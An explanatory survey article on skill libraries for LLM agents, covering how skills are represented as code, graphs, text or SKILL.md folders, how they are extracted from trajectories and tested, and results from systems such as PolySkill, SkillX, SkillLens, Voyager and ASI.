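# Skill libraries for LLM agents: how skills are represented, accumulated and distilled into a single model

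## Skills, skill libraries and the agents that use them

A skill library is a store of reusable procedures that an AI agent can use for new tasks. The agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), a neural network that generates text, chooses what to do next. Each procedure, or skill, records how to do one type of job, such as exporting a report, repairing a failing test or finding a product that fits a description. An agent without a library works out each procedure from scratch and loses it when the session ends. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a coding agent that has fixed one kind of bug a hundred times and still has to work out the fix the next time.

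Some papers call the library a skill bank. People write some of the skills (curated skills) and models write the rest (self-generated skills), as text, program code or graphs. A skill can also be stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, in which case the agent may not need the library when it runs.

### The agent loop and the context window

*Effective context engineering for AI agents*, published by Anthropic, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Suppose a user asks such an agent to export last month's sales report from a web dashboard. Software around the model assembles a prompt from the request, some general instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, perhaps a command to open the dashboard's front page. The software carries out the call, appends the resulting page to the prompt and queries the model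 again. This cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools and produces a message for the user. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Exporting the sales report might take ten rounds, in which the agent finds the reports menu, picks the month, notices that the default time zone cuts off the last evening's orders, changes the setting, exports the report and checks the file.

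At each step $t$, the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. A trajectory is the record of a whole attempt, including its observations, actions and outcome. The agent's backbone is the model that reasons and acts, and researchers call it a policy when they treat it as a rule that gives a probability to each possible action. In *SkillRL*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the policy as $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, d, c)$, where $\theta$ is the weights, $d$ is the task description and $c$ is any extra context, such as the text of a skill.

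All of that text has to fit into the context window, the largest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can handle in one call, including its own output. Every tool result makes the prompt longer, and Bolin warns that an agent making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn could exhaust the window. Anthropic reports that even before the window is full, models recall information less accurately as the number of tokens grows. It attributes this effect, known as context rot, partly to the model's architecture, which relates every token to every other and so makes $n^2$ pairs for $n$ tokens. Even a good skill therefore takes up space in the prompt and can make recall less accurate, so an agent with thousands of skills cannot simply load them all.

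The time-zone trap on the dashboard illustrates the trade-off between keeping a skill in context and training it into the weights. As a line of text in the context, the warning works at once, and an operator can read it and correct it when the dashboard changes. But it uses tokens on every run and is gone in the next session unless some software puts it back. Once trained into the weights, the same knowledge takes up no context and needs no lookup. But this requires training, nobody can read the rule off the weights, and a later correction may disturb other behaviour. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026) traces a general movement since 2022 from weights towards context, and from there to the software around the model. Methods that train skills into a model go in the opposite direction.

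### What counts as a skill

*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest definition, modelling a skill as a main document of instructions, a set of auxiliary resources, and conditions that govern when the skill applies. For a dashboard skill, the instructions would list the steps, warn about the time zone and explain how to check the result. The resources might be a script that renames the file and a sample of a correct report. The applicability condition could be a single sentence, such as "Use this when someone wants monthly figures from the sales dashboard." Not every system uses all three parts, and many skills have no resources.

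Jiang and colleagues define a skill more strictly, as a tuple $(C, \pi, T, R)$ with an applicability condition $C$, an executable policy $\pi$, a termination condition $T$ and a callable interface $R$ (a name, parameters and return values). They argue that all four parts are necessary. Without $C$ nothing determines when the skill fits, without $T$ a calling program cannot determine when to resume, without $R$ no program can invoke the skill, and without $\pi$ there is only a label. This definition suits skills written as code, but it fits short written advice less well. The skills in *SkillRL*, for instance, consist of a name, a principle and a note on when to apply it, with no call signature or formal stopping rule. Since much of the experimental literature is about skills of this kind, the looser definition (instructions, resources, applicability conditions) is more useful.

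A tool is smaller than a skill. It performs one operation, such as clicking a button in the browser or returning the sales table for a given date range. Nothing in it determines when to use it, in what order to use it with other tools, or what to do if the table comes back empty. Jiang and colleagues compare the difference to that between a system call and a library routine in ordinary software.

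A stored memory might record a fact about one occasion, such as that the file exported on 3 October lacked the orders from the evening of 30 September. An agent that retrieves this memory still has to draw the right conclusion from it, though it may well do so. In their review of externalisation, Zhou and colleagues count such records as a skill once the system has turned them into explicit, reusable guidance, such as "set the time zone before exporting".

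A plan is the list of steps an agent draws up for a specific request: open the dashboard, choose September, export, send the file to the finance team. It resembles a skill but applies only to one session and the details of that request. Removing those details, adding a condition of use and storing the result turns the plan into a skill.

These categories overlap in practice. A short program that performs the entire export is a tool for the agent that calls it and a skill in the library that stores it with a description. The label matters little in that case, but the distinction matters more when a paper attributes to "skills" a gain that raw stored trajectories might have produced just as well.

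### From Voyager to the research of 2026

Psychologists and computer scientists had versions of this idea long before LLMs. Jiang and colleagues connect it to procedural memory (knowing how to do something, as opposed to knowing facts) in cognitive architectures such as ACT-R and Soar, and to "options" in reinforcement learning, which are sub-policies with their own conditions for starting and stopping. For LLM agents, the usual starting point is *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which uses GPT-4 to play Minecraft and adds programs to a growing library without changing the model's weights.

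The word "skill" became a product term on 16 October 2025, when Anthropic launched Agent Skills with the post *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*. The post describes skills as "organized folders of instructions, scripts, and resources" that an agent can find and load as needed, and compares writing one to preparing an onboarding guide for a new employee. Each folder has a central file named SKILL.md. Anthropic published the format as an open standard on 18 December 2025. Public collections have grown very large. The survey by Zhou and colleagues lists one platform, SkillsMP, with more than 700,000 skills.

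Research in 2026 moved from creating skills to improving them automatically. Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reviewed work up to May of that year in *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* and sorted the methods by the source of the improvement signal: feedback on single runs, patterns across many runs, tidying the library as a whole, or reinforcement-learning rewards. They caution that, in the reinforcement-learning methods, a reward for finishing the task does not distinguish a better skill from a better model, so it can remain unclear which of them produced a gain.

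### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and GRPO

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to change what a model does. Researchers collect pairs of an input $x$ and a good output $y$, then adjust the weights so that the model gives the tokens of $y$ a higher probability. In symbols, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

When an agent is trained on examples of good output, each example is typically a whole trajectory, often from a stronger "teacher" model. Xia and colleagues use OpenAI's o3 as the teacher. The weakness of this method is that the agent only practises situations that the teacher got into. If the teacher never opened the wrong menu on a dashboard, the demonstrations don't show how to get out of it.

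In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a reward scores them, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward for an agent is often a single number at the end, such as 1 if the right report arrived and 0 if not. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models for mathematics, gives some evidence that training on the model's own current output helps. It compares fine-tuning a small model on correct answers from the model as it currently stands with fine-tuning it on correct answers from the version that existed before this round of training. The two did about equally well early on, but later the model trained on its current answers did clearly better.

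A raw reward of 1 carries little information by itself, because the task may have been trivial. The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) therefore trains a second network, usually about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops that second network. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets an "advantage", its score relative to the group:

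$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Suppose the agent tries the dashboard export four times and succeeds only on the first. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a population standard deviation of about 0.43. The success gets an advantage of $0.75/0.43 \approx +1.73$ and each failure gets $-0.25/0.43 \approx -0.58$. Training then makes the agent's actions in the first attempt more likely and its actions in the others less likely. If two attempts had succeeded, each success would have had an advantage of $+1$ and each failure $-1$.

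If all four attempts fail, or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean and the agent learns nothing from the group. This is one reason to use skills during training, since a hint that lifts the agent from no successes in four to one gives it something to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. In the example, a single success earned 1.73, whereas each of two successes would have earned 1.

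The advantage enters an objective that also keeps the model from changing too fast. For each attempt, training maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

averaged over the group. Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of the attempt under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The clipping removes any benefit from pushing that ratio beyond a narrow band around 1, and the last term penalises drift from a reference model. In this basic form every token in an attempt shares the same advantage, so a sensible step in a failed export gets pushed down along with the mistake that ruined it.

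Many skill methods use both kinds of training in sequence. Xia and colleagues first fine-tune on demonstrations of how to use skills, then run GRPO with groups of eight attempts. The skill text stays in the context during GRPO, so $\rho_i$ compares probabilities given the skills. This objective does not train the model to behave the same way without the text.

### Three recurring test beds

ALFWorld (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a text-based household simulation in which agents type commands to reach goals such as putting a washed apple in the fridge. It has six task types and 3,553 training tasks, with test sets of 140 tasks in familiar rooms and 134 in unfamiliar ones.

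WebShop (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written shopping instructions. Its score gives partial credit for each requested attribute, option or price limit that a purchase meets, while its success rate counts only purchases that earn full credit. Shoes in the right colour but the wrong size, for example, earn partial credit but don't count as a success. Human experts scored 82.1 out of 100 and succeeded 59.6% of the time.

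In search-based question answering, the model alternates between reasoning and querying a search engine before it gives a short answer. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models this way with a reward for exactly matching the reference answer, and tested them on seven datasets that later papers have reused. In the single-hop sets (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA), one fact should normally be enough to answer a question. The multi-hop sets (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle) require combining several facts. According to *MemSearcher* (2025), Bamboogle's questions were chosen so that no single search can answer them.

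*SkillGraph* (2026) uses all three test beds and *Skill-V* (2026) uses ALFWorld and WebShop, so their results are easier to compare than is usual in this field. Both also use the same model as *SkillRL*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open-weight model from Alibaba. In the *SkillRL* results, that model completes 14.8% of ALFWorld tasks without further training and 77.6% after GRPO with no skills, so a skill method has to beat 77.6% to show that its skills help. By October 2026, *Skill-V* had reached 95.3%, which means six or seven failures on a test set of 134 or 140 tasks. On a test set that small, a lead of one or two percentage points between methods is a difference of two or three tasks.

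### What can happen to a skill

Most of the research concerns one of four operations on a procedure like the dashboard export. A person or a model has to write the procedure down in a form that an agent can follow. The library has to accumulate skills without filling up with duplicates and stale advice. The agent has to select the right skill for a request, perhaps from among thousands. Training can also internalise the procedure, so that the model exports the report correctly with no skill text in its context, which researchers call skill-free inference. Other methods, such as MAESTRO, start from a finished library and learn only to coordinate its skills.

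## How a skill is written down

Most skill libraries store skills as program code, a graph of possible actions, plain text, or a folder that combines text with code. These formats differ mainly in how much the skill's author decides in advance. A program specifies every step, while text leaves the agent to work out the details with its ordinary tools.

### Program code

Suppose the agent already has functions for clicking and selecting things in a browser. The dashboard export could then be a short program:

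```python
def export_sales_report(month, time_zone):
    click("Reports")
    select("Month", month)
    select("Time zone", time_zone)
    click("Export")
    report = wait_for_download()
    assert has_orders_from_evening_of(last_day(month), report)
    return report
```

The library stores this function with a description. The agent calls it like any other tool, so a job that took ten rounds of the agent loop now takes one call.

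Code is the easiest form to check, because a computer can run it. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (2025) introduced ASI, a method in which web agents write and verify their own programs as they work. *PolySkill* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the check. After the agent completes a task with ordinary clicks, a model proposes a program that covers the reusable part. The agent then attempts the same task with the program, which enters the library only if that attempt succeeds. This shows that the program works once, on one task. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) adds conditions that a model can check against the page before and after every run. For the export, the conditions might be that the user is logged in beforehand and that a file has arrived afterward.

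The program breaks when the page changes, so if the company renames the Reports menu, the first click fails. The built-in check can also be wrong. The one above fails in any month when nobody placed an order on the last evening. An agent following written instructions might work around either problem, but one that has called a program often can't tell which step went wrong. *WebXSkill* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) calls this trade-off the grounding gap: agents can't execute text directly, and code doesn't give them the step-by-step understanding they need to recover from errors. Its skills are programs that an agent can both run and read.

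Code skills also transfer badly between websites. Yu and colleagues tested ASI and *SkillWeaver* (2025), which stores skills as code files that other agents can call. On unfamiliar sites, the skill reuse rate was below 9% for ASI and below 3% for SkillWeaver.

### PolySkill: separating the goal from the website

PolySkill organizes skills using polymorphism, an idea from object-oriented programming. An abstract class lists operations without implementing them, and each subclass implements them in its own way. The abstract class for shopping sites, for example, declares operations such as searching for a product and adding it to the cart, and the Amazon subclass contains the clicks that perform them on Amazon. The agent can write a longer skill that chains these operations once, in the abstract class, and use it for all shops. For sales dashboards, the abstract class might declare "export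 one month", and the subclass for each vendor would handle that vendor's menus and time-zone setting.

When the agent reaches a new site of a familiar kind, the abstract class gives it a list of operations to work out. Yu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on 137 websites. They compared fixed libraries with libraries that kept growing during the test:

| Success rate (%) | New tasks | New websites | New domains |
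|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 53.8 | 56.2 | 62.3 |
| ASI, fixed library | 52.3 | 54.9 | 57.3 |
| PolySkill, fixed library | 55.4 | 57.6 | 60.1 |
| ASI, growing library | 59.4 | 58.7 | 62.1 |
| PolySkill, growing library | 63.2 | 61.3 | 63.4 |

PolySkill beat ASI throughout, but on new domains its fixed library did worse than using no skills. Most of the benefit came from learning during the test. The smaller gaps are weak evidence because the automatic judge that scored the tasks agreed with people only 85% of the time. The paper also gives conflicting figures for reuse on unseen websites, 31% in its introduction and 73% in its conclusion.

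In a separate experiment with shopping sites, the abstract class helped little on a site where the agent hadn't practised. An agent that practised only on Target's site raised its success rate there from 60.5% to 77.0%, but its success rate on Amazon was 48.5%, compared with 47.3% without skills. The abstract class records that every shop has a search function, but it doesn't include the steps for operating Amazon's.

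### Execution graphs: CUA-Skill

*CUA-Skill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents skills for Windows programs as graphs, to allow for the screen looking different at different times even within one application. Each skill stores the application it belongs to, a sentence stating the user's intent, a set of arguments and an execution graph. Every argument has a range of permitted values, such as a short list for a menu choice or almost any value for a file path.

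A node in the graph is a stage of the procedure, and an edge is an action such as a click, a keystroke or a script. An edge can have a condition that depends on what the screen shows. In the dashboard export, one edge from "report open" would click the export button, and another would close a pop-up if one covered the button. Most graphs have one main path and a few such branches. A second kind of graph records which skills people typically chain together.

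A planning model picks a skill from the library and fills in its arguments. An executor then follows the skill's graph, choosing at random when several edges are valid and have no assigned weights. A separate vision model finds where to click on the screen. If no skill fits, the agent uses single clicks and keystrokes. It also records failed skills so that the planner can try something else.

The library has 478 skills, 29 of which are single basic actions. Chen and colleagues tested them by chaining skills into artificial tasks and running about 1,000 of these on a virtual machine. GPT-5 judged the outcomes, with some human screening, and 76.4% succeeded. The rate was 100% for Excel and 50% for Amazon. Because the tasks were built from the skills, the agent didn't have to choose which ones to use. On the WindowsAgentArena benchmark, where it did have to choose, it completed only 6 of 24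 Excel tasks. Even when the graphs work, the agent can fail because it picks the wrong one, enters the wrong arguments or needs something the library lacks. A graph can also fail when the screen reaches a state that no branch covers or when the vision model misplaces a click.

The skills still raised success on WindowsAgentArena from 34.6% to 50.3% with GPT-5 as planner, from 19.6% to 28.1% with GPT-4o, and from 6.5% to 11.8% with the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-32B. There is weaker evidence that this design is better than others. Agent S3, also built on GPT-5, scored 49.0%, about two tasks fewer out of 153, although it was allowed 50 steps instead of 30.

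### Plain text

A text skill can be a single piece of advice or a full list of steps. The software puts it into the prompt, and the agent follows it with whatever tools it has. If the skill mentions a Reports menu that has since been renamed Analytics, a capable model will probably still find it.

This flexibility makes text hard to check. Text can't be run like a program, so a full test means having an agent attempt tasks with and without the skill, several times each. A simpler, partial check compares the tools and parameters named in the text with those that exist. Errors in text also tend to be harder to notice. A stale program usually crashes, but an agent following stale instructions may produce a plausible report that lists the wrong orders. The agent may also overlook a line or follow one too literally. *SkillX* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-32B, the smallest model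 tested, tended to copy retrieved skills when it should have adapted them.

### Folders with a SKILL.md file

In a folder that follows Anthropic's Agent Skills format, only the SKILL.md file is mandatory. It opens with metadata, including a name and a description, followed by the instructions. The rest of the folder can hold scripts, templates, examples and reference documents. For the dashboard export, SKILL.md might look like this:

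```
---
name: export-sales-report
description: Use this when someone wants monthly figures
  from the sales dashboard.
---
1. Open Reports and pick the month.
2. Set the time zone to the shop's own. The default cuts off
   the last evening's orders.
3. Export the report and run scripts/rename.py on the file.
4. Check for orders from the last evening of the month. If
   there are none, check the time zone again. If it is right,
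   tell the user that nobody ordered that evening.
```

The agent reads the steps and runs the script when a step requires it. Unlike the program above, this version can handle a month with no orders on its last evening.

Most public skills use little of what the format allows. *Inside the Skill Market* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,497 software-engineering skills from four marketplaces and classified 63.8% as instructions alone and 18.6% as documentation. Only 13.6% had scripts or other executable code, and about half contained no examples.

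People can test a folder's scripts like any other software, but the instructions need trial runs, and the two have to agree. In their survey, Zhou and colleagues call such hybrids the hardest form to keep consistent. Cao and colleagues describe folders that call for missing scripts or undefined tools, and others that leave out the setup or what to do after a failure. Scripts also bring security risks. On the marketplace ClawHub, about 48% of the software-engineering skills drew a warning from at least one of two security scanners, though a warning doesn't prove that a skill is malicious.

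### Loading in stages

At the start of a session, the software puts only each skill's name and description into the prompt, so an agent with many skills doesn't have to read every folder. When a description fits the request, the agent opens that skill's SKILL.md, and it opens the other files only if the instructions point to them. Anthropic calls this progressive disclosure.

The saving is easy to estimate for a library of 100 skills. Cao and colleagues found an average SKILL.md length of 2,078 tokens. Assume that a name and description take 60 tokens and that the agent needs one skill for the task:

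- Loading everything takes $100 \times 2{,}078 = 207{,}800$ tokens.
- Loading in stages takes $100 \times 60 + 2{,}078 = 8{,}078$ tokens.

This saves 199,722 tokens, or about 96%. If the agent opens three skills instead of one, the total is 12,234 tokens and the saving is still 94%. Supporting files would add to both totals.

This method adds a step for each skill the agent opens and relies heavily on the descriptions. If the description above said only "dashboard helper", the agent might never open the file with the time-zone warning. With 10,000 skills, the names and descriptions alone would take 600,000 tokens, so a library of that size also needs a search system.

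### SkillJuror: same content, different layout

Staged loading can also apply within a single skill, with a short SKILL.md that points to longer files. *SkillJuror* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this layout helps when the content stays the same. For each task taken from SkillsBench, a benchmark that supplies skills with its tasks, a model rewrote the skill as one flat file, then reorganised that file into a short SKILL.md with supporting files. Automatic checks and a model-based audit looked for lost or altered content, and people reviewed the three doubtful items out of 968.

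GPT-5.4 then attempted 82 tasks five times under each condition:

| Condition | Passed attempts | Pass rate | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 119 of 410 | 29.0% | $0.60 |
| Flat skill | 172 of 410 | 42.0% | $0.54 |
| Staged skill | 189 of 410 | 46.1% | $0.61 |

The staged layout was 4.1 percentage points ahead of the flat one, but the 95% margin of error was 6.0 points, so the true difference could be zero. Having the skill at all mattered more, since even the flat version added 13 points.

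The layout had a clearer effect on how the agent worked. With the staged version, it used an average of 3.85 different skill resources per attempt, up from 1.18 with the flat file, and it went back to them more often late in the task. This helped on a task that involved reproducing code from a research paper, where the agent followed a link to a reference file, ran the tests it found and passed all five attempts, after failing all five with the flat file. But on a video-indexing task, it was sidetracked by repairing paths to helper scripts and passed two attempts, down from five. Overall, the staged version did better on 23 tasks, worse on 15 and equally well on 44.

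Chen and colleagues suggest staged files for work such as code repair, where the agent can look things up as problems arise, and flat files where success depends on exact formats or numerical limits. This is a reasonable guess more than a finding, because the experiment had only five attempts per task. The agent also had the right skill from the start, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would choose among 100 descriptions.

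### SkillX: three levels of detail

The SKILL.md example mixes an overall plan, a routine for exporting a file and a fact about one setting. SkillX, the system of Wang and colleagues, stores these separately:

- **Planning skills** list the steps of a whole task, such as opening the dashboard, exporting the month and checking the file.
- **Functional skills** explain how to complete one of those steps with one or more tools.
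- **Atomic skills** document a single tool, including its usual parameters, its constraints and common mistakes. The time-zone warning would go here.

Each functional or atomic skill has a name, a description of its inputs and outputs, and a pattern of tool calls. The pattern resembles code, but the agent reads it in its prompt and writes its own calls.

To build the library, a strong model, GLM-4.6, attempts each training task four times. It turns a successful trajectory into a plan, leaving out dead ends and failed steps. It then writes a functional skill for each step of the plan and atomic skills for individual tools. Many of these overlap, so the system groups similar ones and asks the model to merge each group or split any skill that has become too complicated. The paper writes merging as addition, $s^+ = s + \sum_i \delta_i$, where each similar skill $i$ contributes a change $\delta_i$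 to the skill $s$. This is an analogy, since the model merges skills by following a written prompt. Two filters then remove skills that are too specific, merely wrap another skill, or refer to tools and parameters that don't exist.

During refinement, the agent attempts the training tasks again with the current skills, and the model uses the new successful trajectories to add skills, revise existing ones or leave them unchanged. SkillX does this for up to three rounds.

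The training tasks may not use many of the available tools. AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates nine apps for tasks such as email, music and payments, has 457 functions but only 90 training tasks. SkillX therefore also explores, steering the agent towards tools that it has never used or that often fail. It then turns the results into new tasks and extracts skills from those tasks in the same way.

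Wang and colleagues gave the skills from GLM-4.6 to two weaker models and to GLM-4.6 itself. Besides AppWorld, they used BFCL-v3, which tests function calls over several turns, and τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. The table gives average success rates without and with SkillX:

| Model (%) | BFCL-v3 | AppWorld | τ² retail | τ² airline | τ² telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 53.7 → 63.7 | 27.7 → 35.1 | 53.8 → 66.9 | 38.8 → 47.5 | 36.3 → 43.8 |
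| Kimi-K2 | 65.2 → 66.8 | 46.9 → 56.4 | 75.6 → 78.1 | 51.3 → 58.8 | 78.1 → 82.5 |
| GLM-4.6 | 76.7 → 79.5 | 60.3 → 64.9 | 76.3 → 82.5 | 70.0 → 76.3 | 70.6 → 71.9 |

Qwen3-32B, the weakest of the three models, gained the most on four of the five tests, but much of that gain didn't depend on the three levels. The older method ExpeL supplies past trajectories and written lessons. When GLM-4.6 produced that material too, Qwen3-32B reached 59.3% on BFCL-v3 and 32.9% on AppWorld. On both tests, its improvement with ExpeL was more than half its improvement with SkillX.

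A model can do better with another model's skills or with its own, depending on the benchmark. On BFCL-v3, GPT-4.1 rose from 49.7% to 60.0% with skills from GLM-4.6, but only to 50.7% with skills it had extracted itself. On AppWorld, it scored slightly higher with its own skills (68.6%) than with GLM-4.6's (66.8%).

Refinement and exploration had mixed effects. With GLM-4.6 on AppWorld, one round of extraction gave 62.4%, a second raised this to 64.3% and a third lowered it to 61.5%. One round with exploration gave 64.6%, and further rounds raised this to 64.9%. On BFCL-v3, no variant with exploration beat two rounds of extraction without it. The headline results for GLM-4.6 match the best variant on each of these two benchmarks, and the paper's rule for when to stop refining also relies on test performance. The reported gains are therefore probably a little too high.

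The best mix of levels also depended on the model. On AppWorld, GLM-4.6 did best with all three levels, Kimi-K2 with functional and atomic skills, and Qwen3-32B with plans alone. All of these skills depend on a particular set of tools, so they are hard to reuse with different tools.

### SkillLens: using part of a skill

SkillX sets the levels when it writes the skills, but a retrieved skill may fit a new task only in part. *SkillLens* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent take just the useful parts. Its library is a graph with four layers. Policies direct a task to a strategy, strategies break down into procedures, and procedures into primitives, which are single actions or tool calls.

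For each partly relevant skill, a model called the verifier starts at the top. It can accept a unit as it stands, skip it, have it rewritten for the current task, or break it into pieces and judge each one separately. If a different company's dashboard needed the same kind of report, the verifier might accept the advice to check the time zone, have the menu steps rewritten and skip the file-renaming script. The agent's prompt then contains only the accepted and rewritten parts. These rewrites don't change the library, but a separate process revises both the skills and the verifier's guidance after failures.

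Each decision requires another call to a model. Yu and colleagues prove that the work of adapting a skill grows more slowly than the skill's size, but only if they assume that few of its parts fail to fit. They report that success on ALFWorld rose from 45.00% to 51.31%, and that accuracy in locating software bugs on a second benchmark rose by up to 6.31 percentage points. The ALFWorld gain is also 6.31 points, so one of the figures may be a mistake.

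## Extracting skills from an agent's experience

A model can write a skill from a task description alone, before any agent has tried the task. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) note in *MIND-Skill* that such skills brought no average benefit on SkillsBench, which they attribute to the lack of experience. For example, a model can't tell a dashboard's default time zone from a request for a sales report. Most methods therefore start from trajectories.

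### From a trajectory to a skill

Suppose a shop in New York wants its September sales report, and the agent does the following:

1. It opens the dashboard and clicks "Customers". There are no reports there, so it goes back.
2. It clicks "Reports" and chooses September 2026.
3. It exports the file. The last order is from 7:52 p.m. on 30 September, although the shop takes orders until midnight.
4. It changes the time zone from UTC to New York. (Midnight UTC is 8 p.m. in New York in September.)
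5. It exports the file again and gets 1,284 orders, the last from 11:40 p.m.
6. It sends the file to the user.

A skill can cover all of these steps or only some of them. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) compares agents that write a skill after the whole task with agents that write one after each subgoal. In this example, steps 2 to 5 make a natural unit because another task might need the same export but end with a chart instead of a message, while step 6 hardly needs a skill.

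The next step is to keep what worked. The skill can leave out the click on "Customers" and the failed export in step 3, but that export is the only evidence of why the time zone matters. A good skill sets the time zone before the first export and lists missing evening data as a sign that the time zone is wrong.

A skill also has to leave out details specific to one run. Li and colleagues tell the model to sort the contents of a trajectory into three groups. It should keep conventions that apply to other tasks but are hard to guess without experience, such as requesting further pages of results until one comes back empty. It should drop anything the task description already implies, and anything that only that particular run could reveal, such as the figure of 1,284 orders.

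Finally, the skill needs a statement of when it applies. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that skills can fail when an agent uses them in the wrong context or follows them too rigidly, so it helps to state when not to use them as well. The result might be either of these:

| | Over-specific skill | Usable skill |
|---|---|---|
| When to use it | For the September 2026 sales report. | When someone wants a full month of orders from the sales dashboard. Not for today's running total. |
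| Steps | Click Reports, choose September 2026, set the time zone to New York and export. | Open Reports and choose the month. Set the time zone to the shop's own, then export. |
| Check | The file should have 1,284 orders. | Compare the last order with the shop's closing time. If the last evening is missing, check the time zone. |

A skill can also be too abstract. "Export the report and make sure it is complete" is correct but adds almost nothing to the user's request.

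### Testing the result

According to *Lifting Traces to Logic* (2026), researchers usually test a new skill by asking a model to judge it or by running it again in the original environment. Running the September task again wouldn't distinguish the two skills in the table, since both produce the right file. A request for October from a shop in Chicago would, because a skill with the time zone set to New York would leave the last hour of the month out of the report.

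Even a new task is an imperfect test, because a capable agent may succeed despite a bad skill. Li and colleagues try to address this by giving the skill to a second agent, which has a fixed prompt and never sees the original trajectory. This agent attempts the task, and a model compares its approach with the original one. Because an over-specific skill would score well by making the original run easy to copy, a separate check penalises details taken from that run. The second agent can still fill gaps in the skill with its own knowledge, so the method only reduces the problem.

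### Voyager: skills from self-chosen tasks

*Voyager* (Wang et al., 2023) gives a Minecraft agent the aim of discovering as many different things as possible. An automatic curriculum chooses each task by prompting GPT-4 with the agent's inventory, its surroundings, and the tasks it has completed or failed so far. In a desert, for instance, the agent should learn to collect sand and cactus before it looks for iron.

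GPT-4 then writes a program for the task, and the software runs it in the game. The next prompt includes any error messages and the game's feedback, for example that the character needs two more planks to make a stick. In a step called self-verification, GPT-4 is given a separate prompt to judge whether the program completed the task and suggest a fix if it didn't. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

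If the program passes, Voyager stores it with a short description. An embedding model converts the description into a vector (a list of numbers) that lies close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings. For a new task, Voyager also converts a rough plan and the latest game feedback into a vector, finds the five closest descriptions and puts their programs into the prompt. New programs can call old ones. Because the successful program becomes the skill, Voyager doesn't have to cut up a trajectory. It relies on instructions in its prompt to write generic, reusable functions that leave out details of the single case.

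Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents tested. Without the library, its discoveries levelled off in the later rounds. Two other components were at least as important. Replacing the curriculum with a random one cut the number of items by 93%, and removing self-verification cut it by 73%.

The clearest evidence about the library comes from four new tasks in a fresh world, with three attempts at each. The table gives the average number of prompting rounds, with the number of successful attempts in brackets:

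| Task | Without library | With library |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 36 (2 of 3) | 19 (3 of 3) |
| Golden sword | 30 (3 of 3) | 18 (3 of 3) |
| Lava bucket | 27 (3 of 3) | 21 (3 of 3) |
| Compass | 26 (3 of 3) | 18 (3 of 3) |

Voyager's library mostly saved time, since the agent still succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without it. The library also helped AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent that failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in 4 with the library.

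Voyager's skill library contributed little to the reported 15.3-fold speedup over earlier systems in making a first wooden tool. AutoGPT needed 92 rounds, Voyager needed 6, and Voyager without its library needed 7.

### ASI: programs from users' requests

Agent Skill Induction (ASI) and SkillWeaver brought similar ideas to web agents. Both papers date from April 2025, and their models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are now well behind the best. Their absolute scores are therefore out of date, but the comparisons within each paper are still informative.

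ASI has users' requests but no correct answers to learn from, so a model judges whether each attempt succeeded. ASI extracts skills only from attempts judged successful. It first removes steps that caused errors and shortens the agent's reasoning from about 88 tokens per step to 13. A model then writes one or more functions and rewrites the attempt to use them.

*Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* gives an example in which the agent opened a shop's reviews, searched them for "satisfied" and sent the answer "2". The rewritten trajectory calls `open_marketing_reviews()` and then `search_reviews('satisfied')`. ASI, the paper's method, deletes everything after the last function call, including the answer, because the replay would otherwise send the correct answer even if both functions were broken. The agent then has to finish the task from where the functions leave off. The functions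 are added to the library only if the agent succeeds, the run uses at least one new function, and every function call changes the page.

On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites, the agent completed 32.7% of tasks without skills and 40.4% with ASI. Agent Workflow Memory, an older method that stores text skills without testing them, reached 36.3%. The gains of 23.5% and 11.3% reported in the paper are relative, and the absolute differences are 7.7 and 4.1 percentage points.

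Testing the skills seems to have mattered more than making them executable. On the shopping site, the agent's success rate was 32.6% with untested text skills and 39.0% when the researchers converted ASI's tested programs to text and put them in the prompt. Letting the agent call the programs directly raised the rate only to 40.1%. The size of the first gain is uncertain, because the main results list 34.8% for untested text skills on the same site. The two sets of text skills also came from different extraction methods, so testing may not explain the whole gain.

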